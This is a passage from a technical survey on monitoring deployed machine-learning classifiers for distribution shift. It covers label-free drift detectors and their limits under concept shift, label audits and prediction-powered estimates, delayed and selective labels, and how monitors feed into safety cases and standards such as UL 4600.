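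These results were certain in advance, because the monitors never read the labels that the experiments altered. Solozobov therefore treats the credit result as a check that no labels had leaked into the monitors. It does not show how often such shifts occur in real lending.

Methods that retrain a model to produce disagreement have the same limitation. Nguyen and colleagues' monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of a pretrained classifier to contradict its own answers on new inputs, then measures how well the classifier still does on a small labelled source sample. When they swapped the class labels in ten data sets, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of the data sets CALD's AUROC for detecting the change stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the tenth, a set of forest data, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the sampling procedure had slightly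 altered the inputs.

CALD did much better when Nguyen and colleagues changed the class frequencies, with an AUROC of 0.92 or more on seven data sets. It missed this change on two others, in which the classes have very similar inputs, so label shift can also be almost undetectable without labels.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* used a more realistic change than flipped labels. Its classifier predicts whether technology workers have sought treatment for a mental health condition, and relies heavily on whether they say their mental health interferes with their work. The researchers fitted a causal model to survey data, then weakened the link between interference and treatment by up to half, as if more people were trying to help themselves instead. Everything else about the simulated people stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and precision from 0.78 to 0.69.

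Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three most important features never gave a significant result, and neither did a monitor based on principal components. A third monitor, which measured the largest change in any of the 22 features, raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 steps, including one where precision was still 0.78. The alarms were somewhat more common in the later steps, but this must have been chance, because weakening the link does not affect the inputs. An operator could easily have mistaken them for successful detections. The overall share of people who had sought treatment differed significantly from the original data at only one step, so knowing how common each label was would not have reliably revealed the problem either.

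Solozobov also cites a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues (2024), which found that fully unsupervised detectors cannot detect concept shift unless the inputs change too.

### How much a monitor can detect

Real concept shifts may change the inputs slightly. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a limit on what a monitor can then achieve. Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's detection rate and the share of samples without a shift on which it correctly stays silent. The limit is

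balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ)

where δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of a whole sample of inputs before and after the shift. An equivalent form is

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + δ

An alarm depends only on the inputs, so the shift can change its probability by at most δ. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a δ of 0.1, no monitor can detect the shift more than 15% of the time. If δ is zero, the detection rate cannot exceed the false alarm rate. Sanderink notes that this special case was already known in other forms.

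Larger samples increase δ if the inputs have changed at all. For independent records, δ is at most the number of records times the distance for a single record. If that distance is 0.0001, δ is at most 0.1 for 1,000 records, but it could be close to 1 for a large enough sample. Even then, an alarm would not show that accuracy had fallen.

Sanderink tested a monitor that averages a model's predicted errors over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. It detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed the labels but not the images, the AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is chance. On a model that ranks up to 100 shares by expected return, the same kind of average was hardly better than chance at identifying the days when the ranking failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55. An index that also used the results of earlier rankings reached 0.72.

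The limit also applies to CUSUM charts computed from unlabelled data, with δ measured over the whole stream, and to disagreement between fixed models. Solozobov suggests that disagreement without any drift in the features would point to concept shift or manipulation, but did not test this. The rate at which fixed models disagree cannot change unless the joint distribution of the inputs changes. Rising disagreement without drift in any single feature would therefore suggest that the features have started to combine in new ways, which tests on single features cannot detect. Disagreement could reveal concept shift if one of the models learned from recent labels, but the monitor would then depend on labels.

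### When concept shift comes with changed inputs

In practice, events that change the correct answers often change the inputs too. COVID-19 brought a new disease and more X-rays with hazy patches in both lungs. In the unaltered Lending Club data, the default rate rose from 13% for loans issued in 2009 to 27% for those issued in 2017, and all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds from 2012 onwards. Some of the extra defaults may have come from riskier borrowers, which would be covariate shift, but the lender had good reason to check its model either way.

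In *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested how well drift alarms indicate when to retrain a model. They trained a classifier on the first 5,000 records of a forest-type data set and treated the rest as a stream. Retraining after every alarm from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the inputs gave slightly higher accuracy than retraining after every 5,000 records, and used half as many labels. This experiment is modest evidence for input monitoring because it covers one data set and does not separate concept shift from covariate shift.

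A concept shift can also become visible if the hospital records its cause. In the example at the start of this section, suppose half of the patients with high blood values now receive a drug that reduces their risk of illness from 90% to 30%. The average risk at high values is then 60%, but the blood values do not reveal the change. If the hospital also monitors prescriptions, it will see that the share of these patients on the drug has risen from zero to half. With prescriptions included among the inputs, the concept shift has become a covariate shift. The rise in prescriptions justifies an alarm but does not provide an accuracy estimate, because the source data contain no patients on the drug. Monitoring treatments, software versions and policy changes can therefore be worthwhile even if the model does not use them.

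None of this guarantees detection. In Solozobov's experiment with noisy features, the alarms did not show whether the outcomes had also changed. In the unaltered data, the size of the drift also poorly predicted the outcomes. PSI for the scores was 1.03 for loans from 2013, of which 16% defaulted, and 0.70 for loans from 2016, of which 24% defaulted.

The change in the inputs can also be too small to detect. Only 3.5% of the card payments in the fraud data were fraudulent. If every fraudster switched to payments that looked like ordinary purchases, the model could miss every fraud, but at most 3.5% of the inputs would differ, so no Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance could rise above 0.035. With 1,000 payments per sample, the test needs a distance of 0.061 even for a single feature, so it could not reliably detect the change.

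The absence of an alarm is more reassuring when harmful concept shifts usually change the inputs too. Suppose such a shift occurs in one month out of ten, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. A month without an alarm then reduces the probability of a harmful shift from 10% to 2.3% if 80% of these shifts trigger an alarm, but only to 8.6% if 20% do. A hospital can estimate the percentage of shifts that trigger an alarm only from earlier shifts for which it has labels, and the next shift may be of a different kind.

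### What each method depends on

The table lists the condition behind each of the main methods and a change that would break it.

| Method | What must be true in deployment | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for changed inputs, used as a sign of harm | Accuracy falls only when the inputs change | The same inputs have new correct answers |
| Weighting for covariate shift | Each input has the same label probabilities as before and also occurs in the source data | A new treatment, or a new kind of patient |
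| Weighting for label shift | Inputs within each class look the same as before | A disease with new symptoms |
| Average confidence and CBPE | The model is calibrated | The model becomes overconfident |
| Difference of confidences | Overconfidence stays at the same number of points | Confidence falls less than accuracy |
| ATC | Right answers below the threshold are as common as wrong ones above it | Confident mistakes become more common |
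| Disagreement as an estimate of error | The ensemble is calibrated | The models share more of their mistakes |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | The models agree on more wrong answers |
| Error limit from a critic | The true labels are no worse for the model than the critic is | A poor search, or new correct answers for old inputs |
| D3M | The rule that links inputs to labels stays the same | Any change in that rule |
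| Tracking predicted errors | More errors lead to more flagged inputs, and flagged inputs that the model gets right do not become more common | New errors on inputs that look easy, or easier inputs that look hard |

When "yes" became right for only 60% of patients with high blood values, at least part of the condition in every row failed. A guarantee against false alarms can still hold after such a change, because it applies only when there is no harmful shift. For instance, tracking predicted errors could keep its false alarm rate of 5% but have at most a 5% chance of detecting the loss of accuracy.

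How plausible these conditions are depends on what the labels describe. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if the camera or the weather changes, so P(Y|X) is nearly fixed for most collections of photographs. Much of the evidence for ATC and agreement methods comes from such collections. Labels for sepsis, default and fraud describe events that also depend on treatment, the economy or what criminals do next, so P(Y|X) can change. ATC's success on ImageNet photographs is therefore weak evidence that it would work for sepsis. A hospital would learn more by testing ATC on its own records with known outcomes from before and after a past change in treatment.

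## What a small sample of labels adds

Concept shift can leave unlabelled data unchanged, so a hospital that wants to rule out a loss of accuracy needs some labels from deployment. The simplest way to get them is a random audit, in which the hospital randomly selects patients from recent admissions, checks whether each one developed sepsis, and counts how often the classifier was wrong. An audit can detect any kind of harmful shift without assumptions about what has changed, but it may require many labels.

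### How many labels an audit takes

Suppose the classifier's usual error rate is p₀ and the hospital wants to detect a rise to p₁. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of labels for a one-sided test:

N ≥ [(z_{1−α} √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_{1−β} √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here α is the false alarm rate, 1 − β is the power, and z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the two values of z are 1.645 and 0.842. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% then requires

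N ≥ [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 252.2

or 253 labels. Smaller falls take far more, because the difference in error rates enters the formula squared.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | 253 |
| 88% | 1,471 |
| 89% | 5,728 |

The formula relies on a normal approximation, and NIST gives a correction that adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) labels, or 20 for the fall to 85%. The figures also assume that the old accuracy of 90% is known exactly and that the test is run only once. A hospital that repeats the audit every month needs a confidence sequence or a stricter threshold, which requires more labels.

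An audit of this size provides little information about rarer events. If 10% of patients develop sepsis, 250 random patients include about 25 with sepsis, so the estimated sensitivity has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Correcting machine-made labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a large number of machine-made labels. In the hospital's case, a second model would give every patient a provisional label, and each patient on whom the classifier contradicts it would count as an error. This machine-estimated error is biased if the second model makes mistakes, but the audited patients show by how much:

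estimated error = machine-estimated error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − machine-estimated error) on the labelled sample

If the machine-estimated error is 8% on the unlabelled patients, and the audited patients have a true error of 12% and a machine-estimated error of 7%, the corrected estimate is 8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

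The method needs no assumption about the second model's accuracy, but that model must not have been trained on the audited patients. The labelled and unlabelled patients must also come from the same distribution, which a random audit of current admissions ensures. With such an audit, the method still works under concept shift, because the correction adjusts if the machine-made labels become less accurate.

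The benefit is a smaller margin of error. For n labelled and N unlabelled inputs, the 95% margin is

1.96 √(σ²_difference/n + σ²_machine/N)

where σ²_difference is the variance, from one input to the next, of the machine-estimated error minus the true error, and σ²_machine is the variance of the machine-estimated error. Suppose the hospital audits 200 patients and has 10,000 unlabelled ones. The classifier is wrong about 24 of the audited patients, and the second model's labels point to 14 errors. If 12 of those 14 are real errors, the margin is 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 for the labels alone. The hospital would otherwise have to audit about 306 patients to get the same precision. But if only 4 of the 14 are real, the margin grows to 5.3 points, and the hospital would have done better to ignore the second model.

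*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing a weight λ from the data:

estimated error = true error on the labelled sample + λ × (machine-estimated error on unlabelled inputs − machine-estimated error on the labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the labels alone. With the good second model, the best weight is about 0.78 and the margin is 3.5 points. With the poor one, the best weight is about 0.17 and the margin is 4.5 points, almost the same as with the labels alone.

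*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares estimating a model's accuracy from human labels alone with estimating it from the verdicts of a language model judge, corrected for the judge's mistakes. The corrected estimate has lower variance only under some conditions. Its advantage is largest when about half of the model's answers are correct, and a more accurate judge extends it to a wider range of accuracies. The method therefore helps less with a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

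### Tracking the error with few labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* introduces PPRM, which uses the corrected estimate in the tracker that otherwise relies on labels alone. At each step, PPRM replaces the observed error with the corrected error from new labelled and unlabelled inputs. The tracker's guarantee against false alarms still holds for any kind of shift and any second model, however inaccurate, because the correction removes the bias. PPRM can use only earlier data to set each step's weight.

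In the experiments, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. The total permitted false alarm rate was usually 25%, which is high for a system that people would stop or retrain after an alarm. The image test gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, and a much deeper network supplied the machine-made labels. The running risk crossed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the tracker that used labels alone raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor of the kind developed for test-time adaptation raised none during the run.

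In a similar second language-model test, a small question-answering model received harder questions from step 200, and its running risk crossed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, and monitoring with labels alone raised one at about step 530.

These gains are modest. The delay between crossing the limit and the alarm fell from 200 steps to 160 for images and from 250 to 220 for questions, saving 40 and 30 labels. A stronger second model helps more. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model tested and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With the weakest model and a fixed weight of 1, the alarm came at step 528, which saved almost no labels. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4.1, so the gain on such questions could now be larger.

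A hospital cannot count on the same improvement for sepsis. A stronger model can often recognise a noisy photograph or answer a hard question, but it cannot predict a future illness from an admission record as reliably. The hospital would also probably deploy a much better sepsis predictor if it had one.

PPRM can also use the deployed model's own outputs. The model's predicted classes would be useless as labels because the model would always appear correct, so the researchers instead measured the squared difference between the labels and the model's probabilities. This version raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone.

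PPRM is sometimes slower than labels alone. An ordinary error rate lies between 0 and 1, but a corrected estimate with weight λ can lie anywhere from −λ to 1 + λ, which widens the margin. The second model must reduce the variance enough to offset this. According to the researchers' approximate formula, the disadvantage of the wider range grows with the distance between the true error and the limit, so the method is least useful for large losses of accuracy, which labels alone would reveal quickly.

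### Separating concept shift from covariate shift

Labels can also help explain an alarm. If older patients have become more common, the hospital may be able to reweight and reuse its old data, but if treatment has changed, it needs new data. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such cases by running two conformal test martingales side by side. The input martingale scores each new input by its distance from the nearest earlier inputs, and the outcome martingale uses the label to score each record by the size of the model's error.

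Once the input martingale detects a change, the outcome martingale starts to weight the old records by how much more common their inputs have become. A classifier learns these weights as new inputs arrive. Ignoring ties, the p-value for a new record is

p = Σ wᵢ × [1 if old record i has a larger error than the new one, otherwise 0]

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the classifier's error on a new patient is smaller than its errors on 20% of older source patients and 5% of younger ones. With 30% older patients, the p-value is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. If their share has risen to 60%, the weighted p-value is 14%, so the same error counts as less surprising. When only the mix of patients has changed and the weights are correct, the p-values stay evenly spread and the outcome martingale has no reason to grow.

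| Input martingale | Outcome martingale | Diagnosis in WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that the weights can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is less certain when both martingales raise an alarm. A new disease can change the inputs and the correct answers together, and a hospital following the table would attribute this to covariate shift alone. Accuracy can also fall below the hospital's limit without an alarm from the outcome martingale. The influx of older patients lowered accuracy to 87%, below the limit, but this error rate would match the one expected from the weighted source data, so the hospital would still need to compare the error rate with its limit.

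Prinster and colleagues tested a harmless covariate shift on survey data about medical expenses. The weighted conformal martingale avoided the unnecessary alarms that an ordinary one raised. They then measured the average delay in detecting concept shifts, counted in labelled records, and compared it with the delay of a betting test that tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true value.

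| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Betting test, same limit | WATCH, 20,000 records between false alarms | Tracking method, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast when both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Most of that advantage disappeared when they controlled the average time between false alarms instead. The experiments supplied a label for every record, but a hospital that audited ten random patients a week would take nearly 12 weeks to collect 116 labels.

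The published theorem needed a correction because it left out the condition that the next record may depend on which records came before, but not on their order. Doctors who changed treatment after three consecutive mistakes would violate this condition. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample to the original theorem. The correction does not affect their experiments, because the condition holds automatically under the covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests.

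### Betting on predictions

PPRM uses predictions to sharpen an estimate based on labels. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, bet on the predictions themselves. For a hospital that wants to know whether its classifier's error rate has risen, each step would work as follows:

1. Fit a simple model on the new labelled records to predict, from some cheap signal X, whether the classifier was wrong.
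2. Apply this model to the new unlabelled records, and compute a score K₀ that rises with the number of errors it predicts.
3. Do the same with M data sets drawn from the source distribution, which gives the scores K₁ to K_M.
4. Multiply the money by (M + 1)K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M), and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/α.

If nothing has changed, K₀ is another draw from the same distribution as the other scores, so the expected multiplier is 1 and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to α. This holds even if the predictions are poor, because the source data sets go through the same procedure. With M = 128, a score 30% above the source average multiplies the money by about 1.3, and 12 such steps in a row would trigger an alarm at α = 5%.

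Unlike PPRM's guarantee, this one depends on what kind of shift has occurred. A test of the overall error rate requires that the distribution of X not change among the classifier's mistakes or among its correct answers. If X is a language model's verdict on each answer, the language model must judge both mistakes and correct answers as accurately as before. A test for changes in the error rate at given values of X instead requires the overall distribution of X to stay the same. An influx of older patients would violate this and could cause a false alarm, because the simple model would predict more errors even if the risk of error at each age had not changed. The hospital must also know the source distribution well enough to sample from it, and any inaccuracy can raise the false alarm rate.

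Tenzer and colleagues tested whether one language model was more accurate than another on mathematics questions. Each step supplied 10 answers with true labels and either 10 or 60 judged only by a third model. Adding the new bet to existing tests increased their power in both cases. The gain was larger with 10 unlabelled answers, although all the tests had low power in that case. In census data, the method detected a rise in private health insurance between 2017 and 2019 with more power than a prediction-powered test or a test using labels alone. These experiments compare two fixed populations, so they do not show how quickly the method would detect a change partway through a deployment.

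### Finding where the model fails

A hospital can also use its labels to learn which inputs the classifier tends to get wrong. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train an audit model on half of a small labelled deployment sample to predict whether the deployed classifier is right. They use the other half to calibrate prediction sets, which are groups of possible labels that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the classifier seems unreliable for a patient, the set might contain both "sepsis" and "no sepsis", so doctors would know not to rely on the classifier's answer.

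The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients, and it holds even if the audit model is poor. The method could meet it by covering every familiar patient and none of a new group that makes up a tenth of admissions. A good audit model makes that less likely, but it has to learn from examples of errors, and with 250 labels and an error rate of 12%, each half contains only about 15.

### Labels that arrive late

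Late labels can bias a prediction-powered estimate even if the original sample was random. Suppose a second model estimates that a lender's model has an error rate of 8% this month. On loans from nine months ago, the true error was five points higher than the second model's estimate, so the lender corrects the 8% to 13%. If the economy has since worsened and the second model now underestimates the error by ten points, the true figure is 18%. The lender could avoid the mismatch by using unlabelled loans from the same period as the labelled ones, but the estimate would then describe the model's accuracy nine months ago.

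According to Prati and de Faria, lag is the only problem with an estimate from delayed labels if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or the label. Credit labels violate this condition when defaults arrive before repayments. The lender should therefore wait until a whole group of loans has reached nine months and include every loan from that group in the estimate.

Acting on the result takes more time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that financial institutions also have to put system changes through strict quality checks, and that six months or more can pass between detecting a possible problem and confirming it with labels.

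### Labels for only some cases

Waiting for labels does not help if some never arrive. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% and varied which cases received labels.

| Cases more likely to have a label | Measured accuracy | Measured precision | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
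| None, labels are random | 75% | 75% | 0.84 |
| Hard cases | 63% | 63% | 0.68 |
| Easy cases | 85% | 85% | 0.91 |
| Negative cases | 75% | 61% | 0.84 |
| Positive cases | 75% | 86% | 0.84 |

Accuracy stayed at 75% in the last two rows only because the classifier was equally accurate on positive and negative cases. Dividing each labelled case's weight by its probability of receiving a label recovered the true figures every time, but the researchers knew those probabilities because they had set them.

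A deployed model can affect which labels go missing. Corbin and colleagues trained models to identify blood tests with predictable results, so that an alert could advise doctors not to order them. If doctors follow the advice, the easiest cases never get labels, and the model seems to get worse. In simulations on Stanford patient records, the measured AUROC was up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to withdraw a model that works.

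The proposed remedy is to withhold a random 5% of the alerts and weight each of those cases by 1/0.05 = 20. This recovered the true AUROC, although withholding fewer alerts makes the weights larger and the estimate noisier. Ordering an unnecessary blood test to get a label does little harm, but withholding a sepsis alert could lead to a patient's death.

Lending has a similar problem because only approved applicants can repay or default. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants, and a second model estimates the credit model's error at 7% for approved applicants and 12% for rejected ones, or 8% overall. The true error among approved applicants is 12%, which is 5 points higher than estimated, so the prediction-powered estimate for everyone is again 8% + 5% = 13%. But if 27% of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the credit model's error for that group is 27%, and the true overall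 error is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 27% = 15%. More labels from approved loans would narrow the margin of error around 13% but wouldn't move the estimate toward 15%.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that when repayment is recorded only for approved applicants, the average error over all applicants is not identifiable without further assumptions. One common assumption is that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay. This fails if loan officers act on information that is not in the records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. For example, if a lender never approves a certain kind of applicant, there are no labelled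 cases of that kind to reweight.

Retraining on approved cases can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an artificial example in which every approved case has a good outcome. A model trained only on those cases moves to the most extreme setting available, because its data include no bad outcomes that would count against that setting.

A lender that wants an unbiased estimate of accuracy can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. If it would normally reject 2,000, approving 2% of them adds 40 loans, each with a weight of 50. About 29 of the 40 borrowers would default in this example. If the other figures were known exactly, the margin of error for overall accuracy would be about 2.8 points.

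## Using a monitor to trigger revalidation of a reliability claim

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether the system can stay in use. That decision depends on what the operator has claimed about the system and on the evidence for those claims. Safety engineers set out both in a safety case (also called an assurance case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular context. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) reports that certification in aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence increasingly requires a safety case.

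### The assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is usually a tree. The top claim divides into smaller claims, which divide further until each rests on evidence, such as a test result, or on a stated assumption. The hospital's top claim could be that its sepsis classifier errs on fewer than 12% of admissions. That claim rests on the error rates from the original test (7% for patients under 65 and 17% for older ones), on the mix of ages, and on the assumption that record-keeping and treatment have not changed since that test.

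Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, put the dependence on the operational profile into a formula:

failure probability = Σ O(x) × [1 if the model is wrong about x, otherwise 0]

Here O(x) is the frequency of input x in the operational profile. For a classifier, this sum equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems. A demand is an occasion when the system must respond. Unlabelled data can update the frequencies O(x), but checking whether the model is still wrong about the same inputs requires labels.

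After a change, engineers must find which parts of the safety case it affects. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners mostly did this by hand. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes writing each piece of evidence as a metric or logical formula and attaching searchable tags. Its example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The safety case treats braking for a non-existent obstacle as harmless because whatever follows the vehicle stays at least its own braking distance behind. If the factory introduces faster vehicles, engineers can search for "braking distance" to find the formula for this condition, and the software can check whether it still holds.

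If all the evidence is still valid, the engineers only update the stored figures. If some of it is no longer valid, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If they can't, they have to rewrite part of the argument. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype of the software but did not measure how many of the affected claims it finds.

### Thresholds derived from the claim

A claim can supply the threshold for a monitor. If a share s of the hospital's patients are 65 or older, the classifier's expected error rate is

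7% + s × (17% − 7%)

This reaches the 12% limit when s is 50%, but a two-sample test on large samples can raise an alarm when s rises only from 30% to 31%.

But a threshold of 50% would be too high, because the 17% error rate for older patients is an estimate. If the test included 300 older patients, the margin of error is about four percentage points. If the true rate were 21%, the hospital would reach its limit when older patients made up 36% of admissions. Testing 3,000 older patients would narrow the margin to 1.3 points and allow a threshold of 44%.

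A threshold is only useful if someone acts when the monitor crosses it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, recommends specifying five things for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often to update it, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and the person or body with authority over it. A plan for the hospital could look like this:

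| Assumption or claim | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 36% of patients are 65 or older | Ages of the past month's patients, updated weekly | 36% | Recompute the error rate within a week | Head of data science |
| Laboratory results reach the classifier as they did in the test | Share of records without a lactate result, updated daily | Twice the usual share | Screen all patients by hand until someone finds the cause, at most one day | Laboratory IT manager |
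| Treatment before a sepsis diagnosis is the same as in the test | Prescriptions and new treatment protocols | Any new protocol | Begin a label audit on the day the protocol starts | Senior sepsis doctor |
| The classifier errs on fewer than 12% of patients | Monthly random audit | Lower confidence bound above 12% | Suspend the classifier the same day | Medical director |

The deadline should depend on how quickly harm can occur. A hospital can take a week to recompute an average, but a robot that has lost a sensor may have less than a second to respond, so it needs an automatic safeguard that acts before a person can.

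### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, calls for this kind of link between a safety case and data from use. Each of its safety performance indicators is a metric with a threshold, used to test a claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that crossing the threshold counts as a violation of the claim, but that a claim can be false even when no indicator has crossed its threshold.

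Lagging indicators record events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn of trouble before a serious loss, for example by counting how often a fail-safe activates unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later lagging results and recalibrating the leading indicators accordingly. For the hospital, this would mean checking its label-free accuracy estimates against the labels that arrive weeks later.

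A drift monitor can serve as a leading indicator if the hospital attaches it to the assumption about ages in the plan above. Suppose that 40% of recent patients are 65 or older. This violates the assumption, but the classifier may still err on fewer than 12% of patients. If the hospital had attached the monitor to the 12% claim, the alarm would count as proof that the classifier had failed.

The argument pattern by Ratiu and colleagues has three main branches. Engineers must show that their indicators cover the safety case well enough, that they collect and analyse violations in time, and that the responses are adequate. Responses can include a lower speed limit, a smaller operating area, new training data or, in an extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road.

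Ratiu and colleagues list 11 objections to their own argument. One is that no set of indicators can detect every way a safety case can fail in an open environment. Others are that engineers may not be able to annotate every branch of a large safety case, that a leading indicator may leave too little time to act, and that restricting use may not prevent a loss. They therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by checking for losses that occur without any earlier violation lower in the safety case. The hospital could similarly count the months in which late labels revealed an excessive error rate but no label-free monitor had raised an alarm. These proposals come from an analysis of the standard, and no field data support them yet.

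### CUBICS

A single failure rate hides differences between conditions. In August 2026, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, presented a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. It works as follows:

1. Divide the operating conditions into situations, using features such as weather and time of day.
2. In each situation, count the successes r and failures f of the component. The data can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs alongside the real system without controlling anything.
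3. Estimate the success rate as (r + 1)/(r + f + 2) and the uncertainty as 2/(r + f + 2). With no data, the success rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1.
4. Weight each situation's success rate by how often the situation occurs, and add them up.

If the system can't identify the situation with certainty, it divides each outcome among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if it assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather.

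Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then applied the method to an object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The table shows the results for people in the images.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
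| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The detector found only a quarter of the people in fog at dawn or dusk. With 22 people in that group, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 44%, but even 44% is well below 65%. The overall rate barely reflects the problem because fewer than one person in a thousand is in this group. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting the detector's use in these conditions or testing it more in them.

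The weighted average across all situations was also 65%, because the frequencies came from the same images as the successes and failures. Weighting becomes useful when the frequencies change. If fog at dawn or dusk rose to 10% of encounters with people, the expected success rate would fall to about 61%. A monitor could detect the fog without labels, but measuring the success rates requires someone to check whether the detector was right.

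CUBICS depends on assigning outcomes to the right situation. Herd and colleagues deliberately misfiled clear-weather results under other situations and concluded that realistic errors do not change the ranking of situations. The estimate for a rare situation is still sensitive to such errors. By their formulas, misfiling 1% of the clear daytime results under fog would make the estimated success rate for fog less accurate, raising it from 25% to 51%, while reducing its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

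The method also assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and gives old results as much weight as new ones. If the detector's success rate in clear daylight dropped to 40%, the estimate would still be 63% after another 424 people. Concept shift could therefore go unnoticed for a long time even with labels. The weighted average also does not cover conditions that nobody thought to include. Adding more features does not easily solve this, because the number of situations multiplies and many have hardly any data.

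### The limit of scale

The hospital's claim allows errors on 12% of patients. Claims about dangerous failures are often far stricter. Suppose a factory claims that its driverless vehicles, in daylight, fail to brake for a person on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the factory needs

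(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives an n of about 30,000. All 30,000 demands must be free of failures and must follow the stated operational profile. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400. At 100 demands a day, 30,000 take ten months.

No label-free method comes close to this precision. An estimation error of one percentage point, or 0.01, is 100 times the claimed failure probability. Average thresholded confidence had a mean error of 0.80 points on ImageNet photographs, which is among the best results for any such method but still 80 times the claimed figure. If the factory estimates accuracy at 99.99% and may be off by a point, the vehicles could be failing on 1 demand in 100.

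Even with better calibration, the factory would again need tens of thousands of labelled examples to check that answers with 99.99% confidence are right 99.99% of the time. Average thresholded confidence has the same problem, because it uses the source error rate to set its threshold. With 10,000 labelled source examples and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold would depend on about one mistake.

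A label-free estimate can still cast doubt on the claim. If the estimate falls to 95% and the method has usually been within two points on similar data, the failure rate is probably hundreds of times higher than claimed. This is a good reason to slow the vehicles down and test them, although the estimate may be wrong if the method's assumptions have failed. An estimate that stays at 99.99% gives almost no support to the claim, because it would probably be about the same if the failure rate had risen to 1 in 1,000.

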